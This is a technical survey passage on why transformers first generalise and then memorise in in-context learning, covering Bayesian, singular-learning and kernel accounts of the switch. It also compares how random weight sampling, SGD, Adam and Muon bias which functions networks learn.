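Some transformers first learn a rule that works on new tasks, then replace it with one that suits only the tasks in their training data. To explain this, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a trade-off in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* like the one in the compression formula, but with training steps in place of examples.

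Both rules are forms of in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its weights. A language model does this when it reads a few words with their French translations and then translates the next word.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

In the simplest experiment, the researchers create $D$ urns before training, each holding balls of $m$ types in random proportions. For each training sequence, they pick one urn and draw balls from it, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The transformer has to predict every ball from the earlier ones, without being told which urn they came from.

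The memorising predictor assumes that only the $D$ training urns exist. It works out how probable each urn is, given the draws so far, and averages their proportions accordingly. If $w_d^{(k)}$ is the share of type $k$ in urn $d$, and $n_k$ is the number of balls of that type drawn so far, then

$$p_M(k) = \frac{\sum_d w_d^{(k)} \prod_j \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}{\sum_d \prod_j \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}$$

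The generalising predictor assumes that the urn could have any proportions, all equally likely. It only needs to count the $n$ balls drawn so far, adding one imaginary ball of each type:

$$p_G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

(The paper's appendix leaves $m$ out of the denominator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.)

As an invented example, suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and the rest of the balls are blue. After ten draws, the predictors give these chances of red:

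| Source of the draws | Balls drawn | True chance of red | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training urn, 80% red | 8 red, 2 blue | 80% | 79.8% | 75% |
| New urn, 50% red | 5 red, 5 blue | 50% | 40.2% | 50% |

More draws from the new urn would make the memorising predictor worse. The probability it assigns to the 30% urn would approach 1, because that urn is the closer match of the two it has memorised.

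The memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal on the training urns, and the generalising predictor on the wider distribution that produced them. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied linear regression, in which each task is a hidden list of weights and the network sees inputs paired with noisy weighted sums. There the generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the weights small. In their third setting, classification, a network can memorise the label of every training item or copy the label of a matching item in its input.

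### Learning the worse predictor first

Training uses only the $D$ tasks, so the memorising predictor has a lower training loss than the generalising one. Yet many transformers approach the generalising predictor first. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on different numbers of regression tasks. With very few tasks, the networks went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they began to memorise. With 362 tasks or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it until training ended.

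The temporary success on new tasks is called transient generalisation. The same extra training can remove a shortfall on one distribution and create one on another. With 64 training tasks, for example, a network that behaves like ridge regression falls short on those tasks. Longer training corrects this but makes the network worse on new tasks.

### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights are the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would give the predictors after seeing the training data $S$. They call the model hierarchical because each predictor is itself Bayesian. By Bayes' rule, the log odds in favour of memorising are

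$$\eta = \log\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \log\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the data, and the second is the preference before seeing any data.

Let $\Delta L$ be the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. An ideal reasoner would gain $\Delta L$ of evidence per step, or $N\Delta L$ after $N$ steps. Neural networks learn more slowly than that. Their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, so that the remaining excess at step $n$ is about $A/n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding this up over training gives

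$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha}$$

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace $N$ with an effective number of steps, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. This part of the derivation is loose because they treat $\gamma$ as a constant, although it absorbs a predictor's own loss, which changes with the number of tasks.

For the second term they assume a simplicity prior, which gives a predictor $Q$ probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is its description length and $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalises complexity. To estimate $K$, they compress the predictor's code and any data it needs, such as the table of urn proportions, with four file compressors and take the smallest result.

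Putting the two terms together gives

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta$$

where $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is shorthand for $\ln 2 \cdot \big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$. The memorising predictor gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. When it is the more complex of the two, $\eta$ starts out negative and the generalising predictor dominates. The loss term then grows until it overtakes the complexity term. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the switching time:

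$$N^* = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a loss difference of 0.1 and a complexity term of 20, the switch comes at $200^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. It is fairly quick, with the memorising weight rising from 12% at about 32,000 steps to 88% at about 48,000.

More tasks delay the switch for two reasons. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so the complexity term grows. The two predictors also become more alike, so the loss difference shrinks. If doubling the number of tasks raised the complexity term to 30 and cut the loss difference to 0.08, the switch would move to about 140,000 steps, 3.5 times as many as before. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time to the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and add that it could approach infinity if the loss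 difference became small enough. In practice the network would then generalise for as long as anyone trained it.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, varying the length of the sequences, the number of dimensions and the width of the network. This gave 72 sets of 11 training runs. For each set they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, and kept the rest for testing.

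| Setting | Match between the formula's predictions and the transformers' |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | mean $R^2$ of 0.97 |
| Classification | mean agreement of 0.92 |
| Urns | mean rank correlation of 0.97 |

They also measured where each network $h$ lay between the two predictors:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions, so the measure is 0 for a generalising network and 1 for a memorising one. Its correlation with the memorising weight from the formula was at least 0.98, even though the formula was not fitted to this measure. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. For example, without $\alpha$ the formula predicted memorisation much earlier than it occurred.

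The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. The researchers also tested its predictions only on sequences from the training tasks.

Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, and the fitted complexity penalty $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. A wider network therefore behaves as if complex solutions were penalised less, which moves it closer to the best function for the training tasks and further from the best one for new tasks.

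File compression measures complexity independently of the network, unlike the prequential coding used for the coloured digits. But the independence is incomplete, because $\beta$ comes from the network's behaviour. The measure also failed in three classification conditions, evidently because a rule can be short in computer code but hard for a transformer to learn. The compressed code for memorising a few items was about as short as the code for copying a label, yet the transformers strongly preferred to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the description length of the copying rule by five in those conditions to get a good fit.

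### Is the generalising solution Bayesian?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had concluded that in-context learning could be non-Bayesian. A Bayesian who knew the training tasks would use the memorising predictor, but their transformers matched ridge regression once the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. More training data made the networks more like the memorising predictor below the threshold, but above it more data made them more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor had a lower training loss.

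Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution. They argue that it can also be the rational choice for a learner trained on a limited set of tasks, if the learner has a simplicity prior and accumulates evidence slowly. Both groups agree that the memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for those tasks, so a network that uses ridge regression still has a higher loss on them.

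The simplicity prior alone may explain only a small part of the delay. In the invented example, a learner that had the same prior but made full use of every step would switch after 200 steps instead of 40,000. The whole delay is optimal only if slow learning also counts as one of the network's limits.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer's predictions became almost identical to the Bayes predictor's after three or four examples. Such evidence that transformers can do Bayesian inference within a sequence does not settle the dispute over which prior a network uses when its training tasks are only a sample of the possible ones.

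The two groups also disagree about what happens with more training. Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold only needed more time to memorise their training tasks. They trained a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000, and the threshold did not move. With up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew as $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of tasks. With more tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. They took this change as evidence that underfitting alone did not explain the threshold.

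Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both the generalising and the memorising predictor over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorising one faster. They expect such networks to memorise eventually. Their longest runs, which lasted 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512, passed the halfway point between the predictors, but memorisation advanced more slowly than the formula predicts.

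Those task numbers are well below the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found, so the runs do not test what happens above those thresholds. Some networks with a constant learning rate also levelled off before they fully memorised the tasks, which the formula does not predict. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs, but the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it disappeared when the researchers lengthened the initial warm-up from 500 steps to 5,000.

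### Complexity measured from the weights

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same function. It describes how a Bayesian learner divides its belief between regions of weight space. After $n$ examples, the region around a solution $u$ has a cost of approximately

$$n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u) \log n$$

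and the learner favours the region with the lowest cost. Here $\ell(u)$ is the solution's average loss. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(u)$ is an effective number of parameters, which is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. A simple solution with a higher loss wins at first, because $\log n$ is large relative to $n$ when $n$ is small. The more accurate solution takes over when

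$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\lambda_M - \lambda_G}{\ell_G - \ell_M}$$

This resembles the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, but here the complexity penalty grows slowly with the amount of data, while theirs stays fixed. The formulas also differ in how strongly the switch depends on the loss difference. If the learning coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about 54,500 examples. Halving the loss difference slightly more than doubles that number, but would quadruple it under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 0.5$.

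Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by measuring how much the loss rose when they slightly changed a trained network's weights. As they predicted, the estimate for memorising networks increased with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalisation began. The estimate unexpectedly stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which may mean those networks had only partly memorised the tasks.

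Their account is qualitative because they could not calculate the coefficient for the ideal predictors, since it is defined for a particular set of weights. The account also describes Bayesian inference, whereas SGD follows a single path through weight space. Like the other formula, it implies that networks should always end up memorising. Carroll and colleagues leave open why networks trained on many tasks never seem to do so.

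### Learning speed and limited capacity

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers an answer based on the circuits inside the network. The tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer could generalise by counting which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, or it could identify the chain and recall its stored probabilities.

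They found two thresholds. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised without first learning to count these pairs of symbols. Near 94, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into those that quickly learned to generalise and those that still had not after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. So which solution appears first depends partly on how fast each circuit forms, not only on the loss and complexity of the finished predictors.

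Above the lower threshold, the time from generalising to the first clear signs of memorisation grew approximately as $(D^* - D)^{-2}$, where $D^*$ is about 7,000 chains. By this formula, the delay is 25 times longer with 6,300 chains than with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the network cannot reliably store more than $D^*$ chains and will generalise indefinitely above that number. If so, the memorising predictor lies outside the hypothesis class, and the gap between the network and that predictor is approximation error.

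Raventós and colleagues found some evidence that capacity matters in regression too. Adding layers to their small transformer or widening its internal representation raised its threshold, although widening their larger transformer had no effect. In both studies, however, training was finite, so we cannot tell whether the network is unable to represent a solution or would reach it only after much longer training.

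### Generalisation as an unfinished solution

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in linear regression the generalising solution is approximately the first part of the memorising one, whereas the accounts so far treat the two as rivals. They analysed kernel methods, which learn like very wide networks with a fixed neural tangent kernel. As with the sine waves, these methods learn patterns in order of their eigenvalues. Here the patterns are polynomials in the input, and the low-degree ones come first.

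The degree-one part of the memorising solution predicts from the average of the training tasks. The degree-three part estimates the current task from the examples. When the training tasks average to zero and vary equally in all directions, the prediction for a new input $x_{L+1}$ after $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions is

$$\hat f(x_{L+1}) \approx \frac{d}{L+d+1} \left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\, x_i\right) \cdot x_{L+1}$$

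if each input coordinate has variance $1/d$. With many examples, this approaches ridge regression. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the estimated weights are on average 64% of their true size. Nothing in the expression depends on the individual training tasks. Their details enter through terms of higher degree, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. Transient generalisation is then a form of underfitting, and needs no separate preference for a simpler predictor.

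This account predicts that the shape of the set of tasks matters more than their number. Turnbull and Simon tested an extreme case by choosing four tasks in three dimensions that averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the four training tasks after a billion samples.

They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation, and removing it entirely kept the transformer generalising throughout training. The memorising predictor's loss differed only slightly between these sets and the number of tasks was the same, so the formula of Wurgaft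 and colleagues does not obviously explain why the switching times differed so much. Turnbull and Simon derived their theory only for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, so it may not extend to urns or Markov chains.

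## Same network and data, different search: random sampling, Adam and Muon

Turnbull and Simon changed the training tasks and kept the network and its training the same. Researchers can also keep the network and the data the same and change only how they choose the weights. A bias that remains after that change probably comes from the network and its starting weights, while one that disappears comes from the training method.

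### Random weights already favour simple functions

The most drastic change is to leave out training altogether. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe a network by its parameter-function map, which links each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, so random weights produce some functions more often than others. If $\theta$ is a random setting and $f_\theta$ the function it gives, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is

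$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta\left[f_\theta = f\right]$$

A simplified example shows why this probability is higher for simple functions. Suppose a network has $N$ weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and a function needs particular values for only $k$ of them because the others don't affect the output. Then at least $2^{N-k}$ of the $2^N$ settings give that function, a share of at least $2^{-k}$. A function that needs 10 fixed weights turns up about once in 1,000 draws, and one that needs 30 about once in a billion.

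*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measures this preference on functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network that can represent all of these functions. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, which cancels this fall, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

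A slightly weaker preference would not be enough. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ would grow as $2^{0.1K}$. Functions with a complexity of 100 bits would then have about 1,000 times the total probability of the simplest ones.

The researchers weakened the preference by drawing larger weights. In a network with tanh units, this leads to a chaotic regime, where small changes to the input can completely change the output. Each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that random weights nearly always gave a complex one.

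They then trained both versions with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The version with larger starting weights made more errors on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner with no preference among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs did no better than guessing. Larger starting weights also increased errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

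Both versions have the same hypothesis class, so the bias researchers call architectural also depends on how they draw the starting weights. With ReLU units, the scale of the weights barely changes $P(f)$, though it can change which function SGD finds.

### SGD compared with random sampling

To compare random weights with training, imagine drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training set $S$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving network computes $f$ is

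$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits $S$, where $P(S)$ is the total probability of those functions. The data rule out functions but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest. If SGD ends at each function about as often as this formula predicts, it adds little bias of its own.

Mingard and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training images and identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so there are $2^{100}$ possible functions that fit the training set. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and compared the results with a million random samples.

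A function's probabilities under SGD and random sampling usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. Average test error was slightly higher with SGD (1.88%) than with random sampling (1.61%). On a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, Adam had the lower error, at 4.59% compared with 5.41% for random sampling.

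This experiment tests random sampling only indirectly. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues sampled from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only when the network is infinitely wide. They also used tasks with two classes and very small test sets, on which both methods made few errors.

### Guess and check

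Guess and check avoids this approximation by drawing random weights for a real network until a set fits every training example. The number of draws needed limits it to very small training sets. With two classes, random guessing labels all of 16 examples correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and all of 32 examples about once in four billion.

Chiang and colleagues used guess and check to argue for the volume hypothesis, which is that weights fitting the training data and generalising well fill much more of weight space than weights fitting it and generalising badly. If so, SGD is likely to end at weights that generalise well even without a helpful bias. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in how SGD was initialised. It started from unusually large weights, which make a network very confident as soon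 as it fits the data, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD stops improving.

With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from those starting weights was 83.6% accurate, about the same as guess and check at 82.8%. Standard starting weights raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% but didn't help guess and check, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without constant terms doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them.

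They then varied the network's width and depth. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess and check, and width did not change the chance that random weights fitted the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Extra layers reduced accuracy under guess and check, and either reduced it or made no difference under SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute this loss of accuracy to the architecture, since it also occurs with random weights.

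The narrowest network was much more accurate after training on 400 images, so it can represent a better function than the one SGD finds from a few images. More data closes that gap, which suggests that the gap comes from estimation error, the error due to limited data. But wider networks did better with the same few images, and Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could produce the same improvement in a narrow network.

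However, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check generalises better as depth increases in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network. Depth can therefore help or hurt even without gradient descent.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to larger training sets and ten classes. They used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method walks randomly through the settings, steering away from combinations it has already visited often. They estimated how common each combination is from the amount of steering needed.

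The table compares the most common test accuracy among random weights that fit the training set with the accuracy after training. It covers the basic network, which they trained with a version of Adam for two-valued weights, using all the images at every step:

| Training images | Digits, random weights | Digits, trained | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
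| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 points to 9 on the clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data is scarce, which would explain why the studies with 16 and 10,000 images disagreed. The trend is less clear in relative terms. On the digits, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on the clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In most of these tests, networks with random weights also did better when they were wider, unlike in Peleg and Hein's, so the benefit of width may not always come from SGD.

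Evidence from trained networks is broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalise. It adds that more research is needed to confirm any specific version of the hypothesis.

### Adam and a bent boundary

Gradient methods also differ from one another. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Without the averaging, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient:

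$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$$

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared this rule and full Adam with gradient descent on points in a plane. One class has two clusters, centred at $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$. The other has a single cluster at $(-0.375, 0)$. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. The Bayes-optimal boundary is close to

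$$2x_1 + |x_2| = 0$$

which is a V lying on its side around the single cluster. A vertical line at $x_1 = 0$ also separates most of the points. It misclassifies about 0.6% of them, compared with less than 0.1% for the bent boundary.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training changes only the weights $w$ that each unit applies to the input, while its output weight $a$ stays at $+1$ or $-1$. With a simplified loss, $-y f(x)$, gradient descent pushes a unit in the direction

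$$a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot x > 0] \; y\, x\right]$$

This is an average over the points that activate the unit. Take a unit with $a = 1$ whose weights point to the right, 20 degrees above the horizontal. Nearly all of the upper cluster and 86% of the lower one activate it, so their vertical pulls mostly cancel. The paper's formulas give a push of about $(0.110, 0.012)$, which is only 6 degrees above the horizontal. Gradient descent follows this push, so the unit turns towards the horizontal axis. The sign rule replaces the push with $(1, 1)$, which is 45 degrees above the horizontal.

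Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps aligns every unit with the horizontal axis, which gives the vertical boundary. Under the sign rule, units with a positive output weight end up pointing along one of the two diagonals. Units with a negative output weight alternate between steps up and steps down, so they end up pointing left. Together, the two groups of units give a bent boundary close to the optimal one. Both rules start from the same random weights, and the proof requires the clusters to be far enough apart.

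The proof uses the average gradient over the whole distribution, as if the network had unlimited data, so estimation error can't explain the vertical boundary. Unfinished training can't explain it either, because the proof describes where the directions of the weights settle in the long run. However, the simplified loss has no minimum, because the network can always lower it by increasing its weights. The proof therefore doesn't show that gradient descent misses the minimum of the usual loss.

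With cross-entropy loss and 5,000 training points, the boundaries had similar shapes. In this test, which used wider clusters, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent. Moving the clusters closer together raised the difference to 0.6 points. Gradient descent's shortfall on the training distribution is small because a single straight boundary classifies almost every point correctly.

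### Adam on datasets with shortcuts

The differences were larger when the test data broke the link between a shortcut and the label. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with SGD and Adam on several such datasets:

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Joined digits and photographs | worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
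| Joined digits and photographs | worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase function with a shortcut bit | test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first task, a small red or green patch predicted the class in training. On the test images, the SGD network's predictions matched a linear classifier's 95.5% of the time and the Adam network's matched 84% of the time, so the Adam network had learned a less linear rule. In the joined images, the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. In the last task, the label depended on an eight-bit staircase function, and a single extra bit was strongly correlated with it.

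Adam also had better worst-group accuracy and slightly better average accuracy on Waterbirds, photographs of celebrities and two text datasets. A bias toward simple functions can help when the test data resemble the training data, so Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that Adam is always better.

Adam does not remove the bias either. The network trained with Adam still relied mainly on the digit, and its accuracy on the worst group of joined images was 14.2%. In the earlier experiments with interlocking crescents, switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. On images of textures, the two optimisers gave almost the same accuracy.

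### Why gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first

Muon is a newer optimiser that equalises progress more than Adam does. Developers have used it to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains its effect with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then by another.

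Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction. The directions are its singular vectors, and the strengths of the patterns are its singular values. Suppose the network has to learn a pattern of strength $s$. If the first layer carries it with strength $u$ and the second with strength $v$, the network's strength is $\sigma = uv$. The pattern adds $\frac{1}{2}(s - uv)^2$ to the loss, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

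$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s - uv)$$

If the two layers start equally strong, they stay that way, and the product changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma\,(s - \sigma)$$

This is the equation for logistic growth. While $\sigma$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, so a pattern that is four times as strong has four times the growth rate. The weak pattern hardly changes until long after the strong one has started growing quickly, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's tiny strength. During this delay the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, so the loss curve plateaus.

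Muon takes the gradient of a weight matrix, keeps its singular vectors and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. In the idealised version, which Dragutinović and colleagues call Spectral GD, $u$ and $v$ both grow at a constant rate until the pattern is complete:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{dv}{dt} = 1, \qquad \sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

All patterns now grow together, and the weakest is complete first. The table applies the two formulas to patterns of strength 4 and 1. Under gradient descent both start at 0.001. The two time scales depend on the learning rates, so only the order of learning is comparable:

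| Method | Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.0 | 43% | 0.7% |
| | 1.6 | 99% | 2.4% |
| | 5.0 | 100% | 96% |
| Equalised updates | 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| | 1.0 | 25% | 100% |
| | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

The derivation assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights are tiny and aligned with the patterns. Muon removes most of the difference in how fast the network learns each pattern, as the preconditioned methods did in the sine-wave experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent trains the attention heads one at a time and Spectral GD trains them all together.

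Both methods eventually learn the whole matrix, so in this example the order of learning doesn't make the final result worse. The order matters when training can reach zero loss in more than one way.

### A bright pixel beside a digit

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using full Muon and a small convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to each image, whose position depended on the digit, so that both the shape and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on digits with the pixel in another digit's position.

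At the default brightness, the SGD network relied on the shape for much longer than the Muon network did, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher. By the end of training, when the pixel and the shape disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Adam also did worse than SGD on digits without the pixel. Training SGD ten times longer did not change which feature it followed more often.

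SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better as it became brighter. The theory of linear networks suggests that this is because SGD learns the stronger pattern first, which is the shape when the pixel is faint. When the pixel is bright enough, SGD learns the pixel first, while Muon learns some of both. The same reversal occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel.

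In both networks, the last hidden layer contained enough information to identify both features, so the optimisers mainly changed how strongly the networks relied on each one. Each feature always gave the right answer on the training distribution, so a network could rely on either or both.

This result also helps explain why the two studies disagree. In the joined images and similar benchmarks, the shortcut is probably the stronger pattern, so learning it first is a disadvantage and Adam does better. An experiment with a faint shortcut gives the opposite ranking, so neither ranking holds for shortcuts in general.

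### Learning a shared solution

Besides the pixel test, Dragutinović and colleagues designed a task that a network could solve either by learning one shared rule or by memorising each case. Seven input sources each represent the numbers 1 to 4 with their own set of vectors, and each source has its own encoder. All the signals pass through one shared hidden layer of 64 units to seven outputs, each with its own decoder. The task is always to turn each number into a particular output vector.

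Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output, pairing each source with the output of the same number and the next one. A network can learn these 14 combinations separately, or it can translate every source into a common internal code that works for any output.

SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also got the 35 combinations it had never trained on right, while the Spectral GD network mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about four, the minimum needed to represent four independent numbers. The Spectral GD network's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, meaning it spread its activity over many more directions.

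Every training combination that uses a common code strengthens it, while only one combination strengthens each separate solution. The common code is therefore the stronger pattern, and gradient descent completes it before the separate solutions have grown much. No error then remains, so the separate solutions stop growing. Equalising the updates removes the common code's advantage, so other factors, such as the random starting weights, determine which solution grows.

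The SGD run shows that the same architecture can represent the common code. Both networks are optimal on the 14 training combinations, but if the test distribution includes all 49, the network trained with Spectral GD falls far short of the best the architecture allows. More examples of the 14 training combinations would not help, because that network already fits them perfectly.

A test with transformers gave similar results, but they depended more on the setup. A two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. It could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, when trained with SGD but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW. SGD failed too with cross-entropy loss, with added normalisation or ordinary feedforward layers, or with smaller attention heads, so it is unclear how often it would have this advantage in standard language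 models.

The researchers also tried to recreate SGD's order of learning. Introducing the training steps gradually did not help Muon. Letting parts of the attention heads start learning one after another did help AdamW, though the result varied a lot with the learning rate. The AdamW result supports the explanation based on learning order.

### Noise from small batches

The derivation for Muon assumes that every step uses the exact gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that random variation between small batches can bring back the one-at-a-time order. Consider a single pattern with gradient $a$, and add random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The average update is then

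$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(a + \xi)\right] = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{\tau}$$

if the noise is normally distributed and $a$ is small compared with $\tau$. For example, with $\tau = 1$, gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 give average updates of 0.08 and 0.31. Without noise, both updates would be 1. The noise makes the sign wrong nearly half the time when the gradient is small, so the average once again depends on the gradient's size, and stronger patterns grow faster.

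In a two-layer linear network, noise restores only part of the delay between learning one pattern and the next, and the effect is stronger with more layers. The calculation assumes the noise is equal in all directions, but real batch noise isn't. In experiments on reconstructing a matrix, small batches did produce a clear learning order.

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained larger networks with Muon. With smaller batches, an image transformer had a lower effective rank and tended to be more accurate on new images. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Lower rank is consistent with a preference for simple functions, but it doesn't show that the networks learned their patterns one at a time.

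The differences that Dragutinović and colleagues found appeared even with small batches of 64 images in the pixel test and 14 examples in the shared-code task. The noise from sampling these batches may have been too weak compared with the gradients, or of the wrong kind, to remove the differences.

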